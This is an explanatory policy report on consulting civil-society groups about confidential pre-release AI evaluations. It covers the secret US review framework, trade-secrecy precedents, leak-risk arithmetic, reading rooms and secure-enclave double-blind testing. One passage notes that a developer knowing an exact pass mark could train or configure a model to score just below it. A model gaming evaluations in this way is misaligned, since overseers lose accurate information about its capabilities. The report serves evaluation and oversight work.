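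Officials had meanwhile told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. The Wall Street Journal first reported this a week after the order, in the article the Hindustan Times carried. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the instruction came from officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and that CAISI was still testing models for internal use. Officials had also made CAISI take down a May announcement of new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

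The Journal's sources were anonymous, and some saw the halt as part of a struggle between officials. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* likewise called it a fight over who reviews the models and how much the public sees. In its reply to the Journal, the White House praised Cairncross but did not identify any published assessment that had done harm.

Members of both parties objected. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, demanded the specific justification for the halt. Khanna also quoted a finding by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute about the Chinese model Kimi K3, so some results were still getting out in August. ABC News reported that the centre had no permanent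 leader by November, and PBS News reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A group could not have relied on CAISI's assurances about how officials would use the group's advice.

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework had been ready on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed today* (2026) reports that several large technology companies went to Washington on 4 August to review the current version, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. An official conceded that the framework was unclassified but said this did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it.

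Outsiders had to rely on leaks to learn what the framework contained. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed-source models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define either term. Developers were to submit models as close to launch as possible, and officials from several agencies would review them. Axios reported that the framework should also contain rules on confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure. Because the framework was private, a civil-society group hoping to advise on a covered model could not read the secrecy terms that might apply.

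Protect Democracy filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked the court to order four agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and to produce the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. The group argued that the documents would arrive too late under ordinary FOIA timetables because new models were already going through the review.

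In a wider campaign that followed, more than two dozen organisations signed a letter asking the White House to release the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the campaign. The signatories included the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute, and the consumer groups Free Press and Public Citizen. They argued that secrecy would reduce public trust in the government and could entrench the largest developers. They also wanted the White House to inform Congress. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

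In a joint filing on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record. The government refused the request on 30 October despite the September agreement, as The Information reported. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a second-hand report from the small news site Bot Mutiny, gives the fullest account and describes the government's letter and its index of the withheld documents.

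| Records | Pages | Description | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 1 | 7 | Draft executive order of 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 | 46 | Emails and one letter telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | National security, the same information-sharing law, confidential business information |

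The government withheld all 60 pages and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on those grounds.

The national-security claim is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. The FOIA exemption for national security covers only properly classified material, and according to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage". If the framework was already classified on 4 August, the company staff who reviewed it should have had clearances; otherwise, someone classified it after competitors had read it. US rules allow officials to classify a document after receiving a request for it, but only if a senior official takes part personally. Alternatively, the companies may have seen a different version. The order made the 30-day window and the trusted partners public, so it is difficult to see why the government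 could not release any passages that merely repeat those facts.

### Should the thresholds and process be public?

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This argument is persuasive for the tests themselves. A task built from a foreign state's hacking methods would reveal what US intelligence knows about them. If a developer learned the exact pass mark, it could train or configure a model to score just below it. The names of trusted partners may also come from confidential customer lists, as the government told Protect Democracy, and an attacker might want to know which companies hold a powerful unreleased model.

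Protect Democracy accepts much of this. It is suing for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the process and criteria for granting access, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Without this information, it argues, Congress cannot oversee the reviews, courts cannot examine decisions they do not know about, and excluded companies cannot find out why they were excluded. Independent evaluators also cannot tell whether the government tests for failures like July's break-in at Hugging Face.

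Smaller developers also have more reason to want the thresholds, because they need to know whether their next model is covered. Officials could meet much of that need by publishing a threshold in words, such as "able to attack a well-defended company network without expert help". Google already reports whether its models have met its alert thresholds, without revealing its test questions.

A convener should use the same distinction to decide what to withhold. It can justify withholding tasks, exact scores and partners' names, but it should publish who decides, by when, on what kind of evidence and with what right of appeal. Civil-society groups can advise on all four points, but the US government consulted only companies about them.

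### Four ways to consult around a secret

A convener that cannot declassify the file can write an unclassified summary. Intelligence agencies do this routinely, often by writing a less sensitive version of a report that more people can read. All 12 groups could take part, and they could discuss the summary with their colleagues if it contained no company secrets. But the people who wrote the classified report also decide what the groups learn about it. They may leave out an embarrassing fact along with the dangerous ones. They may also refuse to combine several harmless facts, because US rules let officials classify a compilation that reveals more than its parts.

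Officials can consult the groups on process alone without sharing classified material. The groups can advise on which harms the government should test for, whom it should warn about a failure and how long a review should take. They can do this in public, months before a model arrives, without signing a confidentiality agreement. But this kind of consultation doesn't show them whether officials followed their advice or whether a particular model is safe. For example, they would never hear that a model's safeguards had failed badly in one language.

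A cleared intermediary, such as a retired judge or an independent scientist, could read the file on the groups' behalf. The groups would submit questions, the intermediary would look for the answers, and officials would check the replies for secrets. British courts use a similar arrangement when the government relies on secret evidence. A cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the person whom the court has excluded, but after reading the evidence the advocate usually needs permission to discuss the case with that person. The advocate may therefore be unable to ask the person a question that would show the evidence to be wrong.

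An intermediary for an AI consultation would have the same difficulty, though the convener can reduce it. The groups' questions reveal nothing secret, so the groups should be able to send more after they read the first replies. The intermediary also needs enough technical knowledge to notice a weak test, which few retired judges have.

The remaining option is to give security clearance to a few members, who then advise the rest. The cleared members can question the testers directly and follow up on vague answers, but their colleagues get conclusions without reasons. The cleared members may also come to see the matter as officials do, since officials are the only people they can discuss it with. The United States has used this approach in trade policy for decades. That experience is indirect evidence for AI, but it is much richer than the evidence from AI itself.

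### Cleared trade advisers and the ACTA agreements

The Trade Act of 1974 set up committees of outsiders to advise the US government on trade negotiations. Members with clearances can read confidential negotiating proposals and comment on them before the government settles its position. Separate committees represent industries, farmers and trade unions, and a committee added later covers the environment.

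Three features of the system would suit an AI consultation. The law requires the committees to report on a finished agreement by a fixed deadline, the government publishes those reports, and the trade representative must tell the committees when the government departs significantly from their advice. Clearance did not stop the unions on the labour committee from using its December 2015 report to openly oppose the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a large agreement that the government wanted Congress to approve.

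Confidentiality rules kept advisers from explaining their objections while the trade talks were still going on. In May 2015 Michael Wessel, a cleared adviser to the labour committee, wrote in Politico that critics of the Trans-Pacific Partnership were right to worry, but that he could not reveal which proposals he had objected to. Union members could read his conclusion but could not judge it. By the time the labour committee reported in full, the negotiators had finished. For an AI developer, the equivalent point would be the day it releases the model.

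The trade committees also had years to clear their members and build up knowledge. A convener with a month would need a standing group cleared in advance, so it would have to choose members before knowing which harms a model might cause.

US officials used NDAs instead of clearances to share part of the draft Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a treaty on enforcing copyrights and trademarks. In March 2009 the US trade representative's office refused to release the draft to Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group that had requested it under FOIA, saying that the documents were classified on national-security grounds. Later that year the office showed the draft internet chapter to about 40 selected people, who signed NDAs. Most worked for companies, trade associations and law firms, but some were staff of Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group. Knowledge Ecology International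 had to use FOIA to find out who had seen the chapter.

The NDAs let critics read the text while it could still change. They also barred those critics from discussing it, so the people who were free to speak had no text to cite. The negotiating governments published a draft in April 2010, after leaks and a protest from the European Parliament. The treaty's supporters could not point to any obvious damage to national security from the publication, so the original classification was probably broader than necessary.

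ACTA is the closest of these cases to the AI framework. In both, officials cited national security to resist a public request and chose which outsiders could read the text. The trade office at least let one digital-rights group read it. Groups that receive a similar invitation should ask whether the material is really classified. If officials can show it to uncleared people under an NDA, they may be able to publish part of it.

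### The US law on advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 limits officials' choice of outsiders. It applies when a federal body sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders to get collective advice. The group's membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the tasks it has to perform. The agency must file a charter, announce meetings in advance, open them to the public and make the committee's papers available.

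An agency can close all or part of a meeting for reasons that include protecting classified information and trade secrets, if a senior official explains the decision in writing. Trade committee meetings can also be closed if the discussions would seriously compromise US negotiating positions. The balance rule still applies to closed meetings, so even a committee that meets entirely in secret must have a fair mix of members.

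That rule is hard to enforce. In 2008 a federal appeals court refused to decide whether the trade committees needed more public-health members, because it found no legal standard for measuring balance. Other courts have been more willing to consider the question, but a group that sues over its exclusion cannot be confident of winning.

The Act does not cover every confidential consultation. It does not apply when a developer convenes the groups itself, and the government's regulations exempt meetings at which officials seek each person's individual advice instead of a group view. A US agency could probably avoid the Act by asking the 12 invented groups for 12 separate letters. If it asked them to agree on a recommendation about release, it would probably need a charter, and a month is too short to get one. Separate letters would be quicker and would keep nine objections from turning into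 a bland compromise. But the groups would lose the Act's guarantee of balance, so they should ask the agency to follow the balance rule voluntarily.

A current lawsuit may show whether using a contractor creates another gap in the Act. In September 2026 the Pentagon commissioned Project Meridian, an initiative on future military technology whose co-leaders include Elon Musk, and had the non-profit MITRE run it. Three watchdog groups sued on 2 November, alleging breaches of the rules on open meetings, records and balance. On 23 November Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's records, including those MITRE holds, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She described the committee's activities as closed to the public but has not yet decided whether the Act applies. If she rules that it does,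 an agency could not easily avoid the Act by hiring a contractor to run its AI consultation.

### What UK law and practice allow

The UK has no equivalent of the US Federal Advisory Committee Act, so no statute requires a British institute to consult a balanced range of groups. But the UK does have secrecy rules that make some kinds of consultation easier.

The government classifies material as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. Most government work is OFFICIAL, which can include quite sensitive material and does not require formal national-security vetting. Regular access to SECRET material normally requires a Security Check, for which an employer or department has to sponsor the reader. An institute that can write its summary at OFFICIAL could show it to all 24 readers under ordinary confidentiality terms. Trade officials have done something similar since 2020, sharing some negotiating information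 with advisory groups whose members sign confidentiality agreements.

Separately from these labels, the Official Secrets Act 1989 can make it a crime to disclose certain information about security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime. Most of its offences concern officials and contractors, but section 5 can also apply to a charity worker to whom an official has entrusted protected information in confidence, even if she has signed nothing. Prosecutors would generally have to prove that her disclosure was damaging and that she knew or had reason to believe it would be. The maximum sentence is two years, and the Act has no public-interest defence. The Act could well cover a working attack on a defence network, but probably not a finding that a model gives worse answers to disabled users. Before the session, the institute should tell readers in writing which items, if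 any, it believes the Act covers.

Groups left out of a consultation can make requests under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000. Unlike under the US Act, a department that relies on the general national-security exemption must weigh the public interest in disclosure against the interest in secrecy. A requester can therefore argue for the release of a process document even if withholding it has some security value. This balancing test does not apply to information from the intelligence agencies, including GCHQ, so a department can withhold a paragraph they supplied to a report without applying the test, while a requester can still argue for the release of the rest.

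British courts have also developed rules for fair consultation. A public body should consult while its plans can still change, give people enough information to respond intelligently, allow them enough time and take their answers seriously. Judges adapt these duties to the circumstances and may not apply them when a body informally asks a few chosen groups for their views. Still, an institute would have trouble describing its process as a consultation if it showed 12 groups a one-page summary two days before release.

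The UK also has a working example of a cleared intermediary. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is an outsider who can read secret material and whose reports go to Parliament. The reviewer spends months or years studying how officials use their powers, a much slower pace than that of AI model releases. A British institute could appoint a similar reviewer for AI evaluations before it has a file to share. This reviewer could check each unclassified summary against the classified original, as one technically strong group could do with a company file, and report any important omission in a sentence that officials would find hard to censor.

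## Limiting leaks and responding to them

Contracts and secrecy laws can punish a reader who leaks, but they don't prevent lost notes or stolen passwords. A convener also needs practical precautions suited to the ways the material is likely to get out.

### Four kinds of leak

Carelessness is the most common cause of leaks. A reader forwards a note to the wrong person or saves it in a folder that anyone can open. In their study of secure access for outside evaluators, Hurel and colleagues describe a leak of this kind at one of Anthropic's contractors. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that the contractor had left open a folder of guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. There was no evidence that anyone had misused the contents.

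Other people leak in protest. In 2024 OpenAI gave hundreds of artists early access to Sora, its unreleased video generator. On 26 November some of them set up a public web page that let anyone make videos using their access. In an open letter, they complained that OpenAI was treating artists as unpaid testers, using them for publicity, and requiring them to get its approval before sharing anything they made. OpenAI suspended early access for all the artists about three hours later and said that taking part was voluntary. It released Sora to paying customers on 9 December.

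OpenAI could end the leak by switching off access because the model never left its servers, but a convener can't cut off access to a leaked document. Although the artists were individuals using a product, not groups reading test results, a group whose NDA requires written approval for every statement would recognize part of their grievance.

A third kind of leak comes from people who brief the press for advantage, such as a company trying to influence a negotiation or an official trying to win an argument with another department. Outsiders often cannot establish the source's motive. For instance, anonymous sources told the press what was in the secret US framework, though officials had briefed no civil-society groups on it.

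Finally, intruders steal material, sometimes through a supplier the victim trusts. Hurel and colleagues report that in August 2025 attackers stole access tokens for a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used the tokens to copy large volumes of data. A charity that keeps its notes in an ordinary email account depends on the security of that account and of every application connected to it.

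The table gives a rough judgement of how much each precaution helps. Nobody has measured these effects.

| Precaution | Carelessness | Protest | Press briefing | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less detail | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm |
| Supervised reading room | Helps a lot | Helps little | Helps somewhat | Helps a lot |
| Marked copies | Help little | Help little | Help somewhat | Help little |
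| Staged release | Helps somewhat | Helps little | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat |
| Short secrecy period | Helps somewhat | Helps a lot | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat |
| Secure computing | Helps a lot | Helps little | Helps little | Helps a lot |

Physical and technical barriers do little to stop someone from leaking in protest, because that person needs only to remember the main finding and be willing to disclose it. A group has less reason to leak if it knows the date from which it can disagree publicly.

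### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose each reader leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* readers keep the secret is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1%, the chance that at least one of the 24 readers in the invented example leaks is 21%, and with 48 readers it would be 38%. But the 1% is an assumption, and the chance for 24 readers would be only 2.4% if *p* were 0.1%, and 71% if it were 5%. The formula is therefore better for comparing two plans than for predicting whether a leak will happen.

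The true risk also differs from the formula's result because some people are more likely to leak than others. Suppose 23 readers each have a 0.5% chance of leaking and one has a 12.5% chance. The average is still 1%, and the chance of at least one leak is 22%, almost the same as before. Without the riskiest reader, it would fall to 11%. The convener rarely knows who that reader is and may wrongly suspect the loudest critic. The convener can more reliably identify risky habits, such as using a shared email account, and help readers change them.

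Leaks are also correlated, because the same event can give many readers a reason to leak. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer misleadingly announces that the groups support the release. If it does, each reader's chance of leaking rises to 5.5%; otherwise it is 0.5%. Each reader's overall chance is still 1%. The overall chance of at least one leak is 18%, lower than the formula gives, but it is 11% without the misleading announcement and 74% with it. The convener can influence that risk by getting the developer to agree beforehand on how it will describe the groups' views.

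People outside the consulted groups also have the material. If 40 people at the institute, the developer and an outside evaluator already hold it, and each has the same 1% chance of leaking, the risk of a leak is 33% before the institute invites anyone. Adding 24 readers raises it to 47%, an increase of 14 percentage points, compared with the 21% risk if those readers were the only people with the material. Staff have leaked or stolen company secrets before. Hurel and colleagues cite 2025 US charges against a former Google employee accused of stealing details of the computing systems the company uses to train AI.

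### Multiplying by harm

A 21% chance of a leak may be acceptable for a summary but not for a working attack, so the convener needs to multiply the probability of a leak by the harm it would cause. It can give the full file a harm score of 100 and the summary a score of 10. These scores are arbitrary, but they let the convener compare ways of sharing the material.

| Who sees what | Chance that the full file leaks | Chance that the summary leaks | Expected harm |
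|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 see the full file | 21.4% | None | 21.4 |
| Four see the full file and 20 see the summary | 3.9% | 18.2% | About 5.8 |
| All 24 see the summary | None | 21.4% | 2.1 |

In the middle row, the full file contributes 3.9 to the expected harm (3.9% of 100) and the summary contributes 1.8 (18.2% of 10). Giving the full file to only four people cuts the expected harm by nearly three-quarters, although the chance that something leaks is still 21%.

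The result depends on how harmless the summary is. If its harm score were 50 instead of 10, the middle row would come to about 13. A convener that leaves the most dangerous fact in the summary therefore gains much less from restricting the full file.

The arrangement also gives the four full readers more influence than the other 20, so the institute could choose two who can follow the method and two who work directly with affected people.

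*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains that leaked safeguard details help attackers, while leaked test questions mainly spoil later tests. The convener should therefore score the two risks separately. Embarrassment to the developer should not count towards either score, because the worst findings would then look the most dangerous to share, even when no attacker could use them.

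### The RUSI risk matrix

The study by Hurel and colleagues, published by the defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, offers a more detailed way to judge which access is risky. It covers outside evaluators of closed models, which developers do not release for download. The researchers rated how much each type of access, such as reading a model's internal workings, contributes to each type of security risk. They rated the contribution high where the access is a main route to the harm, medium where it meaningfully helps, and low where it helps only a little or indirectly.

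A consulted group would mostly receive what the study calls evaluation data and results. The researchers rated that type of access as follows.

| Risk | Rating | How access could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Not applicable | |
| Rebuilding its capabilities | Medium | Results reveal what it can do and how development is going |
| Tampering with the model | Low | Results give similar clues |
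| Bypassing safeguards | Medium | Results reveal known weaknesses and defences |
| Using the model as a weapon | Low | Descriptions of threats could help attackers choose targets |
| Accidental exposure | High | Readers could expose sensitive findings and methods |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Attackers could break into the systems that hold the tests |
| Access that continues after it should end | Not applicable | |

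Seeing evaluation results and sending the model questions are the two least risky types of access overall, and altering the model's internals is the riskiest. A developer therefore greatly overstates the danger if it treats 24 readers of a summary like 24 people with a copy of the model.

Only accidental exposure is rated high, so precautions against carelessness should come first. The study recommends security training, secure places to handle the material, login details that expire automatically and an agreed duty to report incidents. It makes developers and evaluators jointly responsible for training and reporting. The convener could provide all of this for a small charity by lending each reader a locked-down laptop for the consultation and collecting it at the end.

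These ratings come from workshops, research and public incidents, and the researchers call them indicative. A high rating does not mean that a leak is likely, so it cannot be converted into a value of *p*. The categories can also obscure intent. The study classifies the 2023 spread of Meta's LLaMA model as accidental exposure because Meta sent the model to approved researchers without adequate protection. But someone then put the full model on a file-sharing network, presumably on purpose.

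### Less detail and reading rooms

Leaving out detail is the easiest precaution and the only one that still helps after a leak, but it weakens the advice readers can give. A reader who sees only that safeguards failed "in some languages" can't say which communities to warn. For each detail, the convener can ask what advice would change if readers didn't have it.

A supervised reading room lets people see more without giving them copies. The best-documented example is from the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a trade agreement that the EU and the United States began negotiating in 2013. The dispute over secrecy concerned the consolidated texts, which showed the two sides' positions side by side. At one stage, the US embassy in Berlin offered to let 140 German officials read them but admitted only one member of parliament, according to Correctiv's *35 square meters of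 transparency* (2016).

In December 2015 the EU trade commissioner announced reading rooms for TTIP texts in all 28 EU capitals, open to members of national parliaments. IISD's *European Commission gives in to pressures for increased transparency of TTIP texts* (2016) reports that Members of the European Parliament had their own room, where they could take handwritten notes. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by the Coordinator of Transatlantic Cooperation* (2016), Germany's coordinator for transatlantic cooperation welcomed the Berlin room for giving every member of the Bundestag access.

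That access was limited. Correctiv reports that the Berlin room opened twice a day for two hours at a time, and that readers had to book a slot and lock away their phones. In War on Want's *What I didn’t read in the TTIP reading room*, a German member of parliament described having to sign the visitor rules and then sitting at one of eight computers with about 300 pages to read. To finish in two hours, she would have needed to read a page every 24 seconds. With all eight computers in use in both sessions, 16 people could read each day. At that rate, the roughly 630 members of the Bundestag would have needed about 40 working days to get one session each.

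The restrictions provoked anger. Moody (2016), in *A Tiny Cell With An Omnipresent Guard, Visitors Just Twice A Day*, thought German politicians would find the conditions insulting, not least because the documents were only in English. Public opposition to the deal was already large, and von Hein (2016), in *TTIP reading room*, reports that campaigners had presented almost 3.3 million signatures against it the previous November.

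An AI convener could run a better reading room at modest cost. The 24 readers would fit into three sessions of eight, and with a 30-page summary, each would have four minutes a page in a two-hour session. Readers should be able to come back after talking to colleagues about matters that aren't secret. The convener should pay for travel and provide screen readers or interpreters, because a room in the capital otherwise excludes some of the people the convener most needs to hear from. Readers should also be allowed to take notes, but any notes containing sensitive details should stay in the room.

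### The TTIP leak and marked copies

On 2 May 2016, three months after the Berlin room opened, Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of the negotiating texts. They covered 13 chapters, about three-quarters of the existing consolidated texts, according to the Greenpeace statement carried by Common Dreams (2016). The copies Greenpeace received had clearly been treated to make each one identifiable. Greenpeace's *Leaked text shows attempts to undermine EU environment and health protection laws* explains that the organisation retyped them before publishing to remove changes that might expose its source.

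Agence Europe's *TTIP-Leaks* (2016) reported that the leak made the US position public for the first time since the talks began. Within hours, the EU's chief negotiator, Ignacio Garcia Bercero, told journalists that the EU positions in the texts were already well known but that the American ones might not be, according to a New Europe report quoted in Statewatch's *EU-USA*. The leak therefore hurt the US more than the EU, because the EU had already published more.

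Negotiators kept meeting until the autumn, and the talks stopped after the US presidential election in November. The leak gave opponents better evidence, but it would be wrong to say that it ended TTIP, because opposition was already strong and the new president was hostile to such trade deals.

It is also unclear whether the reading rooms failed. A visitor without a phone could hardly have copied 248 pages by hand, and the marks suggest that Greenpeace's source, who may have been an official or someone else outside the reading-room system, had a copy of the documents. A convener that restricts outside readers to a guarded room but lets its own staff email the file to each other leaves the more easily leaked copies unprotected.

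Marking copies is easy in principle. If a document has two possible wordings in each of five places, the convener can produce 2^5 = 32 versions, enough to give each of 24 readers a unique copy. The convener should mark each passage that a journalist is likely to quote, since a single quoted sentence may otherwise contain no marks. Retyping removes marks in the layout or spacing, and paraphrasing removes marks in the wording. Two readers can also find the differences by comparing their copies.

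A mark shows which copy leaked, but the recipient may not have leaked it, since an intruder may have stolen the copy or a colleague may have photographed it on a desk. Secret marks damage trust if readers discover them, so the convener should say at the start that every copy is marked. It should also give marked copies to its own staff and the developer's. Changes made to the text as marks must never affect its meaning, because two groups would then be commenting on different facts.

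### Staged release and shorter secrecy

The risk of a leak depends on how long people must keep a secret as well as how many know it. Suppose the 1% risk applies to each reader each month. Over six months, the chance that at least one of the 24 readers leaks would be 1 − 0.99^144, or 76%. If secrecy ended after the first month, it would be 21%. The real monthly risk probably falls as interest in the model fades, but ending secrecy early would still remove whatever risk remains.

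Staged release also shortens the time readers hold the most sensitive facts. The institute could send harmless background first, discuss the method in the second week and describe the unfixed weakness only in the last three days before comments are due. At the same monthly rate, holding a fact for three days instead of 30 cuts the risk that a given reader leaks it to about 0.1%, and the risk that at least one of 24 readers leaks it to 2.4%. The institute can also stop if material from an early stage leaks.

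Both methods have drawbacks. Staging the disclosure requires more meetings, and readers who learn the most important fact three days before the deadline have little time to think about it. A short secrecy period helps only if the developer can repair the weakness or make its announcement by the end date. If that date moves without explanation, a group that has waited for it has a strong reason to leak.

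### Answering questions without handing over the data

Secure computing lets outsiders learn from confidential data without receiving a copy. In the simplest version, the owner keeps the data on a protected server. A researcher writes a question as code and tests it on invented data with the same layout. The owner reviews the code, runs it on the real data and sends back only the answer.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how outside researchers used this method in 2023 to test whether the recommendation system at Dailymotion, a French video platform, favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion approved their code, and they found that the system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The researchers never saw the underlying data, so the project avoided a long legal review. EleutherAI,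 a non-profit AI research group, and OpenMined, the non-profit that built the software used at Dailymotion, have also demonstrated a way for evaluators to query a private training dataset.

A consulted group could use the method to check a summary by asking, for example, how many of the test conversations were in Welsh, or what share involved a user pretending to have lost a phone. The group would receive numbers, and the conversations would stay on the institute's server.

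A more elaborate version hides the evaluator's test questions from the developer and the developer's model from the evaluator. Both load their material into a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory is encrypted by the chip so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side sends its data only after checking that the fingerprint matches the program it approved. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

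OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK government institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Beers and Toner say the run took "under two hours", so the two figures may cover different things.

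OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not protect real confidential assets. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. Anthropic could see the institute's test code, and the outside researcher could see the full design of the model. The trial therefore tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation and run it together. It did not show that either would trust the system with something valuable.

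In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a later pilot testing a small Google model against two sets of private questions. One set came from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and included questions no model had ever processed. The other came from Singapore's AI safety institute and was meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

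*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the participants' own technical report, describes the pilot's limits. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting it with only public components would have taken too much engineering. They also relied on Google to verify the enclave's signed fingerprint. The security argument depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user. Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner in this pilot, so evaluators had to trust the developer more than the term "double-blind" suggests.

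Most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review. Encryption slows the computer by less than 5%, but a consumer body has no one who can write the code or read the developer's code. The institute could provide a programmer to turn the groups' questions into code, and let the most technical group check the programmer's work.

The enclave could also protect some groups' own secrets. A helpline may know hundreds of phrases that abusers use but be unwilling to give a developer its callers' words. It could remove identifying details, load the phrases into an enclave and learn how often the model helped, without the developer seeing them. The Singapore test suggests this could work for questions about local harms.

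Secure computing reduces leaks from carelessness and theft because fewer people hold copies of the data. It can't stop someone who receives an answer to a query from repeating it to a journalist. The answer can itself be confidential, such as the failure rate in each language. The developer that owns the data therefore has a legitimate reason to refuse some questions, but in OpenMined's projects so far, the data owner has been able to refuse any question. Someone independent should review refusals, because otherwise the developer could reject any question that looked embarrassing.

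### Have consulted groups leaked?

There appears to be no documented case of a civil-society group leaking unpublished AI evaluation results that it read in a confidential consultation. Greenpeace published the TTIP texts but does not identify in its statements who supplied them. The Sora artists were invited individuals, and the incidents in the RUSI study involved companies, researchers, contractors and intruders.

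The lack of known leaks is only weak evidence that groups are discreet. Few confidential consultations like these are on record, so few groups have had the chance to leak, and a careful leaker stays anonymous. Still, a developer that refuses to consult groups because "they always leak" should be able to name an example.

### A response plan

The convener should write its response plan before the first session and give it to every participant. In the invented example, suppose a newspaper reports ten days before release that the institute has found a weakness in the model's safeguards. The article names the language in which the safeguards fail.

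The institute must first check whether the report is accurate and which document it came from. The summary for the groups left out the language, so the leak probably came from someone with the full file, such as a staff member at the institute or the developer. The institute can work that out in an hour if it has kept a list of who received each version. Until it knows, it should say publicly only that it is checking the report. If any of the material is classified, officials may not be able to confirm it at all.

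Assessing the harm is more urgent than finding the source. An attacker could exploit the name of the language the same day, so the developer may have to restrict the model for its existing testers, speed up the fix or postpone the release. If test questions had leaked, the institute would have to stop using them and recheck any later results that relied on them. If the newspaper had printed only the general capability level, which the institute meant to publish anyway, the institute might do best to publish that level early.

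The institute should tell all 12 groups about a leak the same day, before they hear about it from a reporter. It should state in writing which facts they can now discuss and which remain confidential. Otherwise the groups with the most relevant knowledge will stay silent while everyone else comments. The group that works with speakers of the language may need to warn its members immediately.

The institute should then issue a public correction if the report got something wrong or left out something important. If a newspaper quotes only the more alarming of two scores, as anyone could have done with Google's cybersecurity tests, the institute should publish both and explain the difference. If the report is accurate, the institute should confirm it and describe what the developer is doing. It should never deny a true finding just because it was leaked, since it would then lose the trust of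 both the groups and the public.

The last task is to deal with the person responsible without punishing everyone else. Under the TTIP rules that Moody quotes, an unauthorised disclosure allowed the United States to withdraw the texts from "any or all" of the national reading rooms. OpenAI cut off every early Sora tester, but it had a practical reason because the public page was still running on their access. A convener who has shared a document has no such reason, because withdrawing it from the other readers does not undo the leak.

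Collective punishment also makes the invitation less attractive. Under the 1% assumption, a reader who never leaks still faces a 21% chance that at least one of the other 23 will. If one leak ended the consultation for all 12 groups, each group would face roughly that risk of having its work wasted by someone else's leak. Anyone who wanted to stop the criticism, including someone at the developer, could also do it by leaking the file.

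The institute should therefore continue the sessions, if necessary with less detail for a few days. It should remove a reader only on good evidence and after hearing that person's explanation. A marked copy alone is not enough evidence. The independent person who settles disputes over redactions could decide these cases too. If a reader promptly reports an accidental leak, the institute should help them improve their security rather than remove them, or the next careless reader will keep quiet. If a reader leaked deliberately, their group can send someone else. If the group itself approved the leak, the institute can replace it with another from the same category, so that the people it represented keep their reserved seat.

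## Running the sessions, limiting staff time and keeping a public record

In the invented example, the institute has to fit reading and discussion into the month before release, and both its staff and the 12 groups have other work.

### A timetable that leaves time to act

Comments can change a release only if there is time to consider them and act on them. The convener finds the last useful day for comments by subtracting the days needed for both steps from the release date. The table assumes that the institute sends invitations on day 0, the developer releases the model on day 30, and whoever decides on the release needs three days to consider the comments.

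| Advice | Days to carry it out | Last useful day for comments |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model to remove an ability | 21 | Day 6 |
| Add a safeguard and test it | 7 | Day 20 |
| Let fewer customers use the model at first | 2 | Day 25 |
| Postpone the release | 0 | Day 27 |

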